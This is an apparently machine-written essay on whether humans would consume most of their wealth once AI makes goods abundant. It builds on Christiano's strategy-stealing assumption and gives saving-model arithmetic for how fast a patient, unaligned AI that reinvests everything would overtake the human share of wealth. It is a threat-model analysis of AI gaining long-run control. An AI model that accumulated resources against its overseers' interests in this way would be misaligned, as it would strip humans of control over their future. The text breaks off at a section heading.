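# How much of their wealth humans would consume if AI made goods abundant

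## The question and what has to be measured

How much humans would consume if machines did nearly all the work is a question for both economics and AI safety. Goods would be very cheap and the owners of capital very rich. People might satisfy their wants with a small fraction of their income and reinvest the rest, or they might want more as they grew richer. The answer matters most if AI systems own some of the world's wealth. An AI system has no use for holidays or houses and can reinvest nearly everything it earns, so humans' share of the world's wealth shrinks a little every year that they consume a good part of their income. Whether these small losses add up to a large one is a quantitative question.

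### The strategy-stealing assumption

The worry comes from an argument about who will control the long-run future. In *The strategy-stealing assumption*, Paul Christiano (2019) imagines a world in which unaligned AI, whose goals differ from what humans want, controls 1% of all resources and humans control the other 99%. We would hope that humans then also decide what happens to about 99% of the universe. They will if the strategy-stealing assumption holds, which is that whatever an unaligned AI can do to gain influence over the long-run future, a group of humans with similar resources and their own aligned AI can do with similar success. The name comes from game theory, where a player "steals" a strategy by adopting one the opponent could have used. For example, if buying up some resource is a good way to be powerful in a century, a human's AI can buy it too. The assumption requires only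 that humans gain "flexible" influence, which they can put to a purpose later, since they do not yet know what they want in the long run.

The underlying mathematics is a symmetry argument from Jessica Taylor's *Strategies for Coalitions in Unit-Sum Games*. In her game, each player picks an action, the players receive shares of a fixed total, and the rules treat all players alike. Suppose 99 of every 100 players form a coalition. They can divide into 99 groups, each as large as the remaining minority, and have each group choose its actions the way the minority does. The rules treat these 100 groups alike, so each expects the same share, and the coalition expects 99% of the total. More generally, a coalition with at least (k − 1)/k of the players can secure at least (k − 1)/k of the total, for any whole number k above 1. Taylor notes that the argument is harder to apply to the real world.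 The coalition has to know what the minority is doing, and the best way to gain resources usually depends on one's position, so it is not obvious what "copying" another party would mean.

Christiano thinks the assumption is not really true but close enough to the truth to reason with. Of the 23 readers who rated this verdict on the forum page, 18 gave it a probability below 50%. He lists eleven ways the assumption could fail. The one that worries him most is that people may be unable to build aligned AI at all. The eleventh concerns consumption. People care about many things besides their influence over the long-term future, and whatever they spend on those things they do not spend on the future.

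His example keeps the 1% and the 99%. The AI spends all of its resources on influencing the future and the humans spend only a tenth of theirs, and he says it would not be too surprising if the AI ended up with 10% of the influence. The arithmetic is nearly right. Out of 100 units, the AI puts in 1 and the humans put in 9.9, so the AI's part of the effort is 1 / 10.9, or 9.2%. In general, if the AI starts with a share a and humans devote a fraction f of their resources to the future, the AI ends with

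a / (a + f(1 − a)).

The result depends heavily on f. If humans devote half their resources to the future, the AI's share rises from 1% to only 2%. If they devote a hundredth, it rises to just over half. The starting share also matters. An AI that begins with 10% ends with about 53% when humans devote a tenth. Christiano's tenth is an illustration, and he gives no evidence that people would choose it over a half or nine tenths, so most of the work is finding a defensible number to replace it.

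This failure differs in kind from most of the others on Christiano's list. In a comment under the essay, Lukas Finnveden sorted nine of the eleven failures into groups, and this one belongs with those that arise because humans do not care only about flexible long-term influence. The humans in the example have AI as good as their rival's. Taylor's theorem shows what they could secure, but they would rather have something else.

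Christiano describes this loss as a one-time advantage for the AI, and adds that a majority could recover some of it, for instance by taxing savers. Wei Dai called this "too glib" in reply, arguing that if people would on reflection wish they had given the long run more weight, even one such loss could deprive them of much of the universe's potential value. Christiano also includes in this category factors such as scruples about how one acquires resources, or unwillingness to give up present comforts for defence. Consumption figures don't capture these, and the estimate leaves them out.

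### Income, wealth and two ways to state consumption

To estimate anything, we first need to know whether the example means a tenth of everything humans own, set aside once, or a tenth of what they earn, set aside every year. In the yearly case, human wealth grows much more slowly than the AI's, so the gap between them keeps widening.

A few definitions settle this. Wealth is the total value of what a person, or humanity as a whole, owns. The return, r, is what a unit of wealth earns in a year. Income is everything that comes in during the year, including gains that the owner never cashes, such as a rise in the value of shares. Today most income is wages, but Trammell and Patel, in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, an essay on inequality after full automation, argue that the owners' part of total income approaches 100% once labour stops being a bottleneck. Income is then simply r times wealth.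 Consumption is the use of resources that could otherwise have added to productive capital, and saving is income minus consumption. It follows that

wealth next year = wealth this year × (1 + r) − consumption.

The consumption rate out of wealth, m, is consumption divided by wealth. Wealth grows at the rate r − m. The consumption share of income is consumption divided by income, which equals m / r.

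These two ratios are easy to confuse, and confusing them leads to large errors when returns are high. Suppose someone has 10 million in wealth and consumes 500,000 a year, so her m is 5%. If the return is 5%, she consumes her whole income and her wealth stays constant. If the return is 50%, the same 500,000 is a tenth of her income, and her wealth grows by 45% a year. A claim that "the rich consume 5%" therefore needs to specify 5% of what, and a rate measured at today's returns is, by itself, weak evidence of what the same person would do at much higher ones.

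### Diminishing satisfaction and satiation

People who expect humans to save nearly everything tend to think that a person can use only so much. In *Dos Capital*, a reply to Trammell and Patel, Zvi Mowshowitz asks what exactly anyone would do with the Andromeda galaxy. He would gladly take a thousand times what he has now, along with freedom from ageing, and let others own the galaxies.

Diminishing marginal utility means that each further unit of consumption adds less satisfaction than the one before. Economists commonly describe it with a curvature parameter, γ (gamma), where the satisfaction from one more unit is proportional to consumption raised to the power −γ. At γ = 1, doubling consumption halves the value of a further unit, and at γ = 2 it cuts that value to a quarter. If someone with γ = 2 becomes a hundred times richer and consumes a hundred times as much, the next unit adds a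 ten-thousandth of the satisfaction it used to. Under this formula, the added satisfaction stays above zero at every level of consumption.

Satiation is the stronger claim that beyond some point more consumption adds nothing. If a man wants to consume no more than 10 million a year, he consumes half of an income of 20 million but only 0.05 per cent of an income of 20 billion. The share he consumes must therefore fall as he gets richer.

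Diminishing marginal utility sets no such ceiling. Someone who values each additional unit less than the last may still consume half her income, whether it is 20 million or 20 billion. Another unit would do little for her this year, but it would also do little next year, when she will be richer still, and her choice between consuming and saving depends on how the two compare. So a billionaire will not necessarily save his next million just because he gets almost nothing out of it, though people reasoning casually about abundance often assume he will.

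### What counts as consumption

The definition of consumption turns on resources, while in ordinary speech people mean spending. The two come apart often enough to wreck an estimate.

A pleasure flight consumes wealth because it uses up fuel and part of the aircraft's working life. If a robot flies the plane, the flight also uses robot time that could have gone into building a factory. Buying an old painting from another human may cost far more, but it uses up almost nothing. The payment is a transfer to the seller, who can invest the money, so humanity as a whole is as rich as before.

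If the seller is an AI system that owns its own wealth, the sale still uses nothing up, but it moves money from humans to the AI. An ordinary balance sheet would show the buyer no poorer, because he has a painting worth what he paid. But the painting earns no return, while the money does. Unless the AI later buys the painting back at a price that has risen as much as the money would have grown, humans have lost productive wealth and the AI has gained it.

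Suppose humans hold 99 units of productive wealth and AI owners hold 1, and humans spend 5 units in each of these ways:

| What humans do with 5 units | Human wealth | AI wealth | AI share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinvest them | 99 | 1 | 1.0% |
| Burn them as fuel | 94 | 1 | 1.1% |
| Pay other humans for paintings | 99 | 1 | 1.0% |
| Pay AI owners for paintings | 94 | 6 | 6.0% |

Burning the fuel hardly changes the AI's share in a single year, but paying AI owners multiplies it by six, because the wealth humans give up goes to the AI side. Counting all spending as consumption therefore overstates humans' loss when they pay one another and badly understates it when they pay AI owners.

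National accountants draw much the same lines. The UN Statistics Division's *Flows, stocks and accounting rules*, a draft chapter of the 2025 System of National Accounts, gives national accounts two purposes: to measure stocks of economic value and how they change, and to identify who has a claim on that value. The European System of Accounts, under *Acquisitions less disposals of valuables (P.53)*, classes paintings with gold and antiques as things people hold mainly as stores of value rather than for production or consumption. Under its rules on *Transactions in existing goods*, when a firm sells a vehicle to a household for private use, accountants subtract the vehicle from the firm's investment and add it to the household's consumption. This also fits the definition used here, since the vehicle has left production.

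Most purchases mix consumption with transfers. The price of a flight covers fuel and wear, which are consumption, and the airline's profit, which is a transfer if humans own the airline. Trammell and Patel note that people who had to meet a spending requirement might "spend" on something closer to investment, such as research. Mowshowitz doubts that consumption will remain a clear category at all, since he thinks many forms of investment are effectively consumption. He has a point about the labels, but the question of where the resources went still has an answer in most cases. If a rich man's hobby laboratory produces better solar panels, the part of its cost that went into developing them was investment, even if he enjoyed the work.

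### What the estimate takes for granted

The estimate covers only the wealth humans would lose through consumption, so it assumes that they keep secure ownership of what they have. This is its most doubtful premise. Mowshowitz thinks it unwise to expect today's property rights to survive into an age of superintelligence. He endorses Jan Kulveit's criticism of Trammell and Patel, and Kulveit expects the human share of capital to fall to roughly zero because AIs will have the advantage in information. If they are right, humans could lose nearly everything even if they consumed nothing.

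It also assumes that the AI working for humans invests as well as anyone else's. *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, argues that if everybody has about equally good AI advisers, everybody earns the same return and existing fortunes grow at the same rate. Trammell and Patel agree about the advice, though they note that a bigger budget may buy better advice, but they expect large investors to keep earning more because some investments are open only to them. If returns are equal, the human share of wealth can change only through what humans consume or pay to others.

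Finally, returns on capital are high when machines can do the work. Capital has earned modest returns in the past because it needs workers, and a worker gets little use from a third hammer. Machines that work without people remain useful as more are added, and Trammell and Patel think interest rates will probably be many times 5%.

The other side of the comparison is a patient AI, a system that owns or controls wealth and reinvests nearly all of it to gain influence later. Such systems may never exist. Commenting on Christiano's essay, Rohin Shah was unsure how humans could end up with 99% of resources and unaligned AI with 1%, though he could imagine it if people had mostly solved alignment and someone still built an unaligned system by accident or out of malice. Without AI owners, consumption changes only which humans end up rich. Trammell and Patel predict that nearly everything will eventually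 belong to the people who started rich, saved the most and invested for the long run. A patient AI with a large enough starting stake fits that description well, except that it isn't a person.

### The steps of the estimate

1. Convert a rate of consumption into a loss. The measure is the retained fraction: human wealth after a period, divided by what it would have been had humans consumed nothing.
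2. Work out how people would change their saving if returns were very high, and why someone whose wants are satisfied would go on saving at all.
3. Test this against evidence on whether human wants have a limit, and on what the very wealthy consume and save today.
4. Add the wants that could stay expensive: status and goods in fixed supply, the services of other people, longer life and digital experience, and goals that can absorb any amount of wealth.
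5. Add up across people who differ in wealth and in habits, and set the total against AI owners who consume almost nothing.

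## How a pattern of consumption becomes a loss of share

Christiano's example left open whether humans set aside a tenth of their resources for the future once or every year. The difference is clearest when comparing two owners who earn the same return, a person who consumes part of her wealth and a patient AI that reinvests everything. How far she falls behind depends on her consumption over time. If two people have the same wealth and consume the same amount this year, one can still end up with five sixths of what she could have had and the other with almost nothing.

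### From consumption to the retained fraction

Suppose that wealth earns a return r, and that returns and consumption both flow evenly through the year, which keeps the formulas short. Over T years, a unit of wealth that nobody consumes grows by a factor of e^(rT), where e is about 2.718. Every unit that the patient AI owns grows this way. A unit that a human consumes at time t would have had only the remaining T − t years to grow, so by the end she is poorer by e^(r(T − t)). Subtracting all these losses from what her starting wealth would have become gives

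final wealth = e^(rT) × (starting wealth − present value of consumption).

In the present value, each unit consumed at time t counts as e^(−rt), which is the sum that would have grown into one unit by then. Dividing by what she would have had without consuming anything leaves

retained fraction = 1 − (present value of consumption / starting wealth).

Consuming for decades leaves a person with the same wealth in the end as if she had given up a lump sum on the first day and consumed nothing afterwards. The lump sum is smaller if she consumes later. At a return of 30%, consuming 5 units ten years from now costs only 0.25 units of today's wealth, compared with 3 units at a return of 5%.

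The retained fraction is also the f in the first section's formula for the AI's share, so Christiano's result holds if his tenth is a retained fraction. A figure such as "humans reinvest 90% of their income" can't be used in the formula until someone works out its effect on wealth over the whole period.

### Fixed, growing and proportional consumption

Take a person, or humanity as a whole, with wealth of 100 and consumption of 5 in the first year.

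If consumption stays at 5 forever, its present value is 5 / r. At a return of 30%, that is 16.7 of the original 100, so humans keep 83% of what they could have had. They lose 15.8 of the 16.7 in the first ten years, because after that 5 units are small relative to their wealth. At a return of 10%, the present value is 50. At 5% it is 100, so humans' share of total wealth shrinks towards zero. They still own their original 100 and can live on the income indefinitely, but their wealth stays constant while the AI's doubles every 14 years.

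If consumption grows at a rate h that is below r, its present value is 5 / (r − h). With r at 30% and h at 10%, the present value is 25. After fifty years these people consume about 148 times as much as they did at the start, but they have given up only a quarter of their potential wealth, because that wealth has grown much faster than their consumption. With h at 25%, the present value is 5 / 0.05, or 100, and the fraction they retain falls towards zero. If consumption grew any faster, their wealth would run out.

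In the third pattern, humans consume a constant 5% of their wealth each year. Their wealth grows at r − 5% and the AI's at r, so the ratio between them shrinks by 5% a year whatever r is. After 20 years they retain e^(−1), or 37%, and the fraction tends to zero. (With accounts settled once a year, as in the first section's formula, the figure at a return of 30% is 46%, but it tends to zero all the same.)

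| Consumption, from 5 out of 100 | Return | Retained after 20 years | Retained in the end | AI share in the end, from 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 30% | 83% | 83% | 1.2% |
| Fixed | 10% | 57% | 50% | 2.0% |
| Fixed | 5% | 37% | 0% | 100% |
| Grows 10% a year | 30% | 75% | 75% | 1.3% |
| Grows 25% a year | 30% | 37% | 0% | 100% |
| 5% of wealth | any | 37% | 0% | 100% |

"In the end" means that the pattern of consumption and the return both last forever, which won't happen in any real economy. The three rows that end in zero are the same case, because in each of them consumption stays at 5% of wealth.

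The level of people's wants therefore matters less than whether those wants keep pace with their wealth. At a return of 30%, someone who wants a fixed 20 a year instead of 5 loses two thirds of her potential wealth, while someone who starts at 5 and raises it by 25% a year eventually loses all of hers. The level still matters, because someone who wants a fixed 30 a year would consume her whole income at that return and never get richer.

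For any pattern of consumption, the fraction of wealth consumed each year, m, is the rate at which human wealth falls behind, so the total of m over the years determines the retained fraction. A total of 0.7 leaves half, 2.3 leaves a tenth and 4.6 leaves a hundredth. At a steady 5% a year, humans reach those totals after 14, 46 and 92 years. At half a per cent a year, they take ten times as long. If consumption stays fixed at 5% of initial wealth and the return is 30%, m drops so fast that its total over all time is only 0.18, about the total that a steady 5% a year reaches in just under four years.

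A rough estimate of the fraction of wealth that humans retain is good enough if the AI starts with a small stake. If it starts with 1% of all wealth, humans end with about 99% of the total if they retain 83% of their wealth, and about 98% if they retain half. Their final share changes much only if they retain a tenth or less. Errors in the estimate matter far more if the AI starts with 10%, as the earlier examples showed. For m, we need to know whether it settles at several per cent or falls well below 1%, but the difference between 0.1% and 0.01% does not matter over a few decades.

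All of this concerns humans' share of total wealth. If there were no AI owners, a retained fraction of one half would only delay the growth of human wealth slightly, by 2.3 years at a return of 30%.

### Why one year's saving rate misleads

How much of their potential wealth a person loses by consuming depends on how their consumption grows over time, so the share of income they consume in a single year can mislead. People who think about abundance often judge the loss by that share, and would consider a billionaire who consumes a sixth of his income safer than one who consumes half. But at a return of 30%, a person who starts with 100 and consumes 15 every year, half her initial income, always keeps at least half of the wealth she would have had if she had consumed nothing. A person who starts with the same amount but consumes a sixth of his income every year has less than she does after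 about 14 years, and the fraction of his potential wealth that he keeps continues to fall.

The share of income consumed does become informative if it stays constant. Suppose, for illustration, that growth stops once an owner who consumes nothing has become a million times richer. People who always consume a share s of their income then retain a fraction 1,000,000^(−s) of the wealth they would have had by consuming nothing. Consuming a hundredth of income leaves them 87% of that wealth, a twentieth leaves half, a sixth leaves a tenth, and a half leaves a thousandth. So even people who save 95% of their income lose half of it if they keep consuming the other 5% until growth stops.

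A high return therefore helps people whose wants are fixed far more than people whose wants grow with their wealth. Within a few years, the first group's consumption becomes trivial relative to their wealth. The second group's wealth only grows by a given amount sooner, and they lose even that benefit if they respond to the higher return by consuming more. How real savers choose m when returns are high depends on their preferences, which the arithmetic takes as given.

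### Whether the loss happens only once

Christiano calls the loss a one-time advantage for the AI because he considers only long-term preferences. These make up a smaller part of humans' preferences than of the AI's, but they compete on equal terms from then on.

Suppose a person has 100 units of wealth, earns a return of 30% a year, and wants to spend a fixed 5 a year. She can put 16.7 into one account, which pays out 5 a year forever, and the other 83.3 into a second account that she never touches. The second account grows as fast as the AI's wealth, so in effect she loses ground only once, on the day she divides the money. If the amount she wants to spend grows by 10% a year, she needs to put 25 in the first account and has 75 left for the second, but she still loses ground only once.

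If someone consumes 5% of his wealth every year forever, the first account needs the full 100 and the second gets nothing. The gap widens every year. One could still call this a one-time loss of everything, but that would hide the widening.

*A Rough Perspective on Strategy Stealing*, an unsigned blog post on Christiano's essay, separates the two kinds of loss with an example. An investor with $100 accidentally gives $50 to a rival firm. If both then grow at the same rate, she keeps half of the total, so her loss is bounded. If the rival triples its money every year while she only doubles hers, her share falls toward zero, reaching 1.7% after ten years. In the post, the rival is better at investing, and the remedy is to copy what it does. Consumption can open the same gap between equally good investors, and then copying the rival means giving up the consumption. The post also notes that an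 AI that gained a tenth of all power and spent it on making paperclips would cost humanity only that tenth. An AI that consumes its wealth is in the same position as a human who does, so the danger comes from patient AIs that reinvest theirs.

The claim also depends on people keeping to the division. In another comment, Wei Dai noted that it may be false if people's values are not consistent over time. If a woman sets up the second account but moves 5% of it into the first every January, each time intending that transfer to be the last, she will have 36% of the second account left after twenty transfers.

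Christiano's one-time claim refers to his earlier essay, *Why might the future be good?* (2013), which describes a more gradual process. He argues there that natural selection favours patience once each generation can choose the values of the next. Patient investors accumulate wealth, and preferences about what happens to oneself in the near term eventually lose their influence. The two essays are consistent if some humans are patient, because those humans' wealth keeps pace with the AI's and humanity loses at most the share that the other humans owned. But this kind of selection favours any patient owner, human or not. Christiano was optimistic in 2013 because he expected people's long-term values to be mostly altruistic, and that reason doesn't apply if the patient owner is an unaligned AI.

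Wei Dai's "too glib" was a different objection, that even a one-time loss can be large. The objection is weak when the AI starts with 1% and humans want a fixed 5 a year at a return of 30%, because the human share falls only from 99% to 98.8%. It is much stronger when the AI starts with 10% and humans retain a tenth.

No formula addresses the other part of the objection, that people's consumption may be a mistake by their own standards. Wei Dai sees this as one instance of a wider problem. An AI that defers to its owner's short-term preferences will go along with her mistakes, and will do worse for her than one that understands her goals and plans for them. Such an AI, however loyal, would help her consume her share of the future if she asked.

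In his answer, Christiano agreed that he was worried about people who do not understand or care about the long-term future, and about AI giving them new opportunities to mess it up. He was particularly worried that people might hand their resources to an unaligned AI because it seemed a good idea at the time, which is worse than opting out of the competition. The first section's comparison between burning fuel and buying paintings from AI owners supports his view.

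### Postponing consumption until expansion ends

Since early consumption costs the most, humans could in principle wait to consume. Carl Shulman makes this argument in *Spreading happiness to the stars seems little harder than just spreading* (2012). He imagines two neighbouring civilisations that start to colonise an otherwise empty universe at about the same time. The Eudaimonians want to fill star systems with people who have rich, happy lives, while the Locusts care only about expanding as fast as they can. The Eudaimonians could also expand first and consume later, so the Locusts need not take nearly everything, even though they never stop to enjoy anything.

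Shulman thinks the Eudaimonians would be almost exactly as competitive as the Locusts. They can expand at close to maximum speed until they reach the most distant galaxies within range, and only then use their resources to make lives good. They only need to carry the instruction to do so. The probes that settle each star system must copy themselves and navigate, so they need advanced AI and enormous databases anyway. An extra instruction might add a billionth to the data. Since the data are only a small part of a probe's mass, the instruction might slow it by a trillionth. While the Locusts travel 10 billion light-years, the Eudaimonians would fall behind by a hundredth of a light-year, far less than the random effect of meteorite impacts or uneven distances between stars.

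The argument also depends on the race being finite. Because the universe is expanding, probes can only ever reach galaxies within a few billion light-years, so a tiny handicap never has time to add up. If unclaimed resources extended without end in every direction, even a handicap of a trillionth would eventually let the faster probes surround the slower ones and take nearly everything beyond. Shulman argues that the instruction should not get lost on the way, since computers can compare redundant copies and correct errors far more reliably than living things can.

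He also considers the worry that the Locusts would burn up whole star systems for a small gain in speed. Where that helped, the Eudaimonians would at first do the same, because it would increase the resources they could eventually turn into good lives. As the universe filled up, extra speed would gain them less, and they would have no reason to burn the last places they settled.

The Eudaimonians' consumption during the race has a present value of almost nothing, so their retained fraction is almost 1. Humans would not have to be quite so strict. At a return of 30%, a fixed allowance of 1 unit a year out of 100 has a present value of 3.3, and a person who lived on it until growth ended could then consume the other 96.7% of what she might have had. The argument is much less reassuring for humans who consume 5% of their wealth every year. A finite race limits their loss too, but at a return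 of 30% their wealth grows a sixth more slowly than the AI's, and a handicap of a sixth is far larger than one of a trillionth. By the time the AI's wealth has grown a millionfold, they are down to the tenth calculated above.

One commenter under Shulman's post suggested that if settled systems are hard to defend, their owners may have to keep spending everything on weapons and never get to enjoy their resources. The reply was that stars are very far apart, and that owners who could not hold a system for the long term could at least use up its resources quickly. Those owners would consume sooner, but still only after the expansion had passed.

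Another commenter accepted the argument, provided that the Eudaimonians are patient enough to first compete as hard as everyone else, which takes "a lot of foresight and self-control". The reply was that programming self-control into a probe is a different problem from finding a human that patient. That seems right for probes. A human owner could similarly tell an AI to reinvest everything beyond a modest allowance until growth ends. But unlike the people the Eudaimonians plan to create after the race, she is alive during it and may change her mind. If she does, an AI that defers to her current wishes will release the money.

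## How very high returns change what people save

At a return of 30%, consuming a unit of wealth today means giving up far more later consumption than at 5%, which encourages people to save. But the higher return also makes them far richer, so they can afford to consume more now. Economists disagree about which effect is larger. The estimate depends on the answer because m, the fraction of their wealth that humans consume each year, determines how fast they fall behind a patient AI.

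### Two opposed effects

A unit of wealth left alone for ten years grows to 1.6 units at a return of 5% and to 20 units at 30%. At the higher return, consuming a unit today means giving up much more consumption later, which is a reason to save more. Economists call this the substitution effect. There is also an income effect, which is a reason to save less. Someone whose wealth earns six times as much can consume more both now and later, and if she was saving towards a particular sum, she can reach it by putting less aside.

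In *Wealth Taxation and Household Saving*, published by Microeconomic Insights, the economist Marius Ring illustrates the income effect with a falling return. A sixty-year-old plans to spend her retirement touring in a motorhome, but a wealth tax cuts what her savings will earn. If she refuses to settle for a cheaper vehicle, she has to save more than before. By the same reasoning, a higher return would let her save less and still buy the motorhome she wants.

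Which effect is larger depends on how willing people are to consume little now so that they can consume much more later. The curvature parameter γ measures their reluctance to do this. When γ is high, people place little value on even a huge increase in later consumption, so they prefer to consume some of the gain now.

### The share of income saved

Economists make this exact with a standard model of a saver who lives forever, or who cares about her heirs as much as she does about herself. Her γ is the same at every level of consumption, she discounts later satisfaction at a yearly rate ρ, and her wealth earns a constant, risk-free return r.

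Her plan is the best one available if she can't gain by moving a unit of consumption from one year to another. A unit that she saves grows at the rate r. Meanwhile the satisfaction she gets from one more unit falls at the rate ρ, because she is impatient, and at γ times the growth rate of her consumption, because she is getting richer. The gain and the loss balance when consumption grows at the rate

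g = (r − ρ) / γ.

Her wealth has to grow at this rate too, since otherwise she would either run out or pile up wealth that she never uses. Wealth grows at r − m, so

m = r − g = (ρ + (γ − 1)r) / γ,

and the share of income she saves is

g / r = (r − ρ) / (γr).

Fagereng, Holm and colleagues (2021), in *Saving Behavior Across the Wealth Distribution*, derive the same share as a benchmark for Norwegian data. They show that it also holds for people who earn a steady wage, if their wealth includes the present value of their future wages. Because the formula does not include the level of wealth, a billionaire and a shopkeeper with the same γ, ρ and return save the same share of income, and neither saves a larger share merely by becoming richer.

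With ρ at 1%, the formula gives these figures. The last column assumes that a patient AI starts with 1% of all wealth.

| γ | Return | Income saved | Wealth consumed each year (m) | Years until the AI owns half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 80% | 1% | 460 |
| 1 | 30% | 97% | 1% | 460 |
| 1 | 100% | 99% | 1% | 460 |
| 2 | 5% | 40% | 3% | 153 |
| 2 | 30% | 48% | 15.5% | 30 |
| 2 | 100% | 49.5% | 50.5% | 9 |
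| 3 | 5% | 27% | 3.7% | 125 |
| 3 | 30% | 32% | 20% | 23 |
| 3 | 100% | 33% | 67% | 7 |

At γ = 1 the two effects cancel. The saver consumes 1% of her wealth a year whatever it earns, and the share of income she saves rises only because her income rises. People who say that high returns will make everyone reinvest nearly everything are assuming this case, usually without realizing it.

When the return rises from 5% to 30%, the saved share at γ = 2 also rises, from 40% to 48%. But humans then consume 15.5% of their wealth a year instead of 3%, so the AI reaches half of all wealth in 30 years instead of 153. The higher saving rate helps slightly if growth stops at a fixed level rather than on a fixed date. By the time the AI's wealth has grown a millionfold, the γ = 2 saver has kept about a four-thousandth of her potential wealth at a return of 5%, and somewhat less than a thousandth at 30%.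 At γ = 1 and a return of 30%, she would have kept 63%.

As returns rise without limit, the share of income people save rises toward 1/γ. Someone with γ = 3 will never save more than a third of her income, however productive machines become.

The ten-year figures show why a person who gets less out of each further unit should consume more today when returns are very high. At a return of 30%, a unit saved becomes 20 units. Leaving aside her slight impatience, she should save until a unit in ten years is worth only a twentieth as much to her as a unit now. At γ = 1, that happens when her later consumption is 20 times her present consumption. The ratio is about 4.5 at γ = 2, because 4.5 squared is roughly 20, and only 2.7 at γ = 3. The person with γ = 3 therefore wants her consumption to grow slowly despite the high return, and the only way to do that is to consume a lot from the start.

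Impatience matters most when γ is close to 1. At γ = 1, m equals ρ, so raising ρ from 1% to 3% triples consumption. With a 30% return, this cuts the wealth kept after the AI's millionfold growth from 63% to 25%. At γ = 2 and the same return, the same change in ρ raises m only from 15.5% to 16.5%.

The formula breaks down when γ is far enough below 1. With γ = 0.5 and a 30% return, a person who puts off all consumption for ten years can consume 20 times as much, which gives her about 4.5 times the satisfaction. Discounting at 1% a year reduces that by a tenth, so waiting a decade makes her about four times better off, and waiting another decade does the same again. Any plan to start consuming is worse than the same plan begun later, so no plan is best, and the formula gives a meaningless m of −28%. At a 5% return, the formula fails only when γ is 0.8 or lower, but at 30% it fails when γ is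 0.97 or lower. If growth ended on a known date, the best plan would be to save almost everything until shortly before then, which would make her wealth as hard to outgrow as a patient AI's.

### Cheap goods and reinvestment

If AI makes food, clothes and cars ten times cheaper, a family in this model doesn't keep its current standard of living and invest the nine-tenths of its spending that it would save, although it could. People who expect abundance often reason from these lower prices instead of from returns.

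Suppose that everything a person consumes falls to a tenth of its old price, once and for all. Spending x now buys 10x units. One more unit of money buys ten more units of goods, each of which adds satisfaction in proportion to (10x)^(−γ). The value of spending a little more is therefore

10 × (10x)^(−γ) = 10^(1−γ) × x^(−γ).

The price cut multiplies the old value, x^(−γ), by a constant (a tenth, at γ = 2) that is the same in every later year. The tradeoff between spending now and spending later is therefore unchanged, so she spends the same amount as before and gets ten times as much for it.

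The answer is the same when consumption is measured in resources. A family that used to divert 5 units a year from productive capital still diverts 5, but gets ten times as many goods from them. Only someone whose wants were fixed in physical terms, such as one car and three meals a day, would divert just 0.5 units and leave the other 4.5 in productive capital.

Prices that keep falling have a different effect, because money saved will buy more next year than it does now. If consumer prices drop by 10% a year, a saver whose wealth earns 30% in money earns 40% in goods, and the formula applies with r at 40%. At γ = 2, this raises m from 15.5% to 20.5%, so expecting prices to keep falling makes her spend more now. Cheaper machines also affect spending through the return, because each unit invested buys more of them.

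### Saving before the abundance arrives

The formula describes people who already earn the high return. People may expect it for some years before they earn it, and may save less as a result. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) argue that anyone who foresees either rapid growth or human extinction has less reason to save, so real interest rates should rise well in advance. They explain that if we expect to be wildly rich next year, we might as well spend our money "while we're still comparatively poor".

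Suppose a woman with γ = 2 expects to consume a hundred times as much in ten years. Unless her savings would grow ten-thousandfold by then, she does better to spend them now, and to borrow if she can. Unlike the saver in the formula, who gets rich only by saving, she expects to be rich whether or not she saves.

Maresca (2025) calculates how large the response could be in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*. In his model, households with γ = 1 expect an AI that will do all human work and raise productivity growth from 1.8% to 30% a year, but they do not know when it will come. If they expect only the growth, they save less than they otherwise would. For the first 5 to 12 years, they consume more than the economy produces by running down its capital.

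Households behave very differently if their wealth when AI arrives determines how much AI labour each will control. When control is proportional to wealth, they initially save about 80% of output, and one-year interest rates are 10 to 16% instead of 3%. No household gains from the extra saving, because they are identical and all save the same amount. Maresca calls these saving rates "admittedly extreme" and expects real people to respond less.

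His later work gets the opposite result for interest rates. It models people who differ from one another, according to the abstract reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026). Growth in the model rises from 2% to 11%, yet the return on safe assets falls to nearly zero. Blockworks, a financial news outlet, attributes the fall to people who live on wages and have no access to risky investments. They expect AI to take away their income, so they save as much as they can.

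Nicholas Decker raised another objection in Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025). Growth brings better goods as well as more of them, and if money can later buy something much better than anything on sale today, such as a cure for ageing, a dollar may be worth more then than it is now. A commenter in the forum discussion *AGI cannot be predicted from real interest rates* accepted that this kind of argument exposes a weakness in Chow and colleagues' case, but still thought that most investors who expected AI to make them richer would expect each extra unit of consumption to matter less. That seems more likely for most goods, though the exceptions could be expensive.

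What humans spend in anticipation of high returns affects the estimate much less than what they consume once those returns begin. Suppose humans would have owned 99 units of wealth when high returns began, and an AI 1 unit, but humans spend a fifth of theirs beforehand. The AI then starts with a 1.2% share instead of 1%. At γ = 2 and a return of 30%, human consumption in the first year and a half of high returns reduces human wealth relative to the AI's by about as much.

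### Estimates of γ

m depends heavily on γ, rising from 1% at γ = 1 to 15.5% at γ = 2. Economists usually infer γ from the elasticity of intertemporal substitution (EIS), which measures how much faster people's consumption grows when the return rises. With an EIS of 0.5, a return one percentage point higher makes consumption grow half a percentage point faster each year. In the standard model the EIS is 1/γ, so an EIS of 0.5 means γ is 2.

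*Wealth Taxation and Household Saving* (Ring, 2021), the working paper behind Ring's later article, reports that published estimates of the EIS run from 0 to 2. Over that range the formula allows almost any result. At an EIS of 2, people put off consumption for as long as they can, while at an EIS of 0 they want it to stay level. A person who wants the highest level she can keep up forever consumes her whole income, however large it is, and saves nothing.

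The average of the published estimates is also biased. Havranek (2015), in *Measuring Intertemporal Substitution*, collected 2,735 estimates from 169 studies and found that researchers too often discard negative or statistically insignificant results. He calculates that this raises the average by about 0.5. After he corrects for it, estimates based on national totals average zero. *Cross-Country Heterogeneity in Intertemporal Substitution* (2014), a Czech National Bank paper, finds the literature consistent with a mean of 0.5 for the Czech Republic, but with a standard deviation of 1.5.

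Studies that come close to an experiment also find low values. Ring reports that Best, Cloyne, Ilzetzki and Kleven (2020) estimated an EIS of 0.1 from UK mortgages, which would make γ equal to 10. At a 30% return, people with that γ would save only a tenth of their income and consume 27% of their wealth every year.

Studies restricted to rich households, or to people who own financial assets, find systematically higher values of the EIS. These people matter most here because they would own most of the capital when returns rose. A γ of about 2 is therefore a reasonable central guess for them. A γ of 1 is possible, but it would require an EIS twice the Czech paper's mean, and even that mean looks too high after Havranek's correction.

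### Norway's wealth tax

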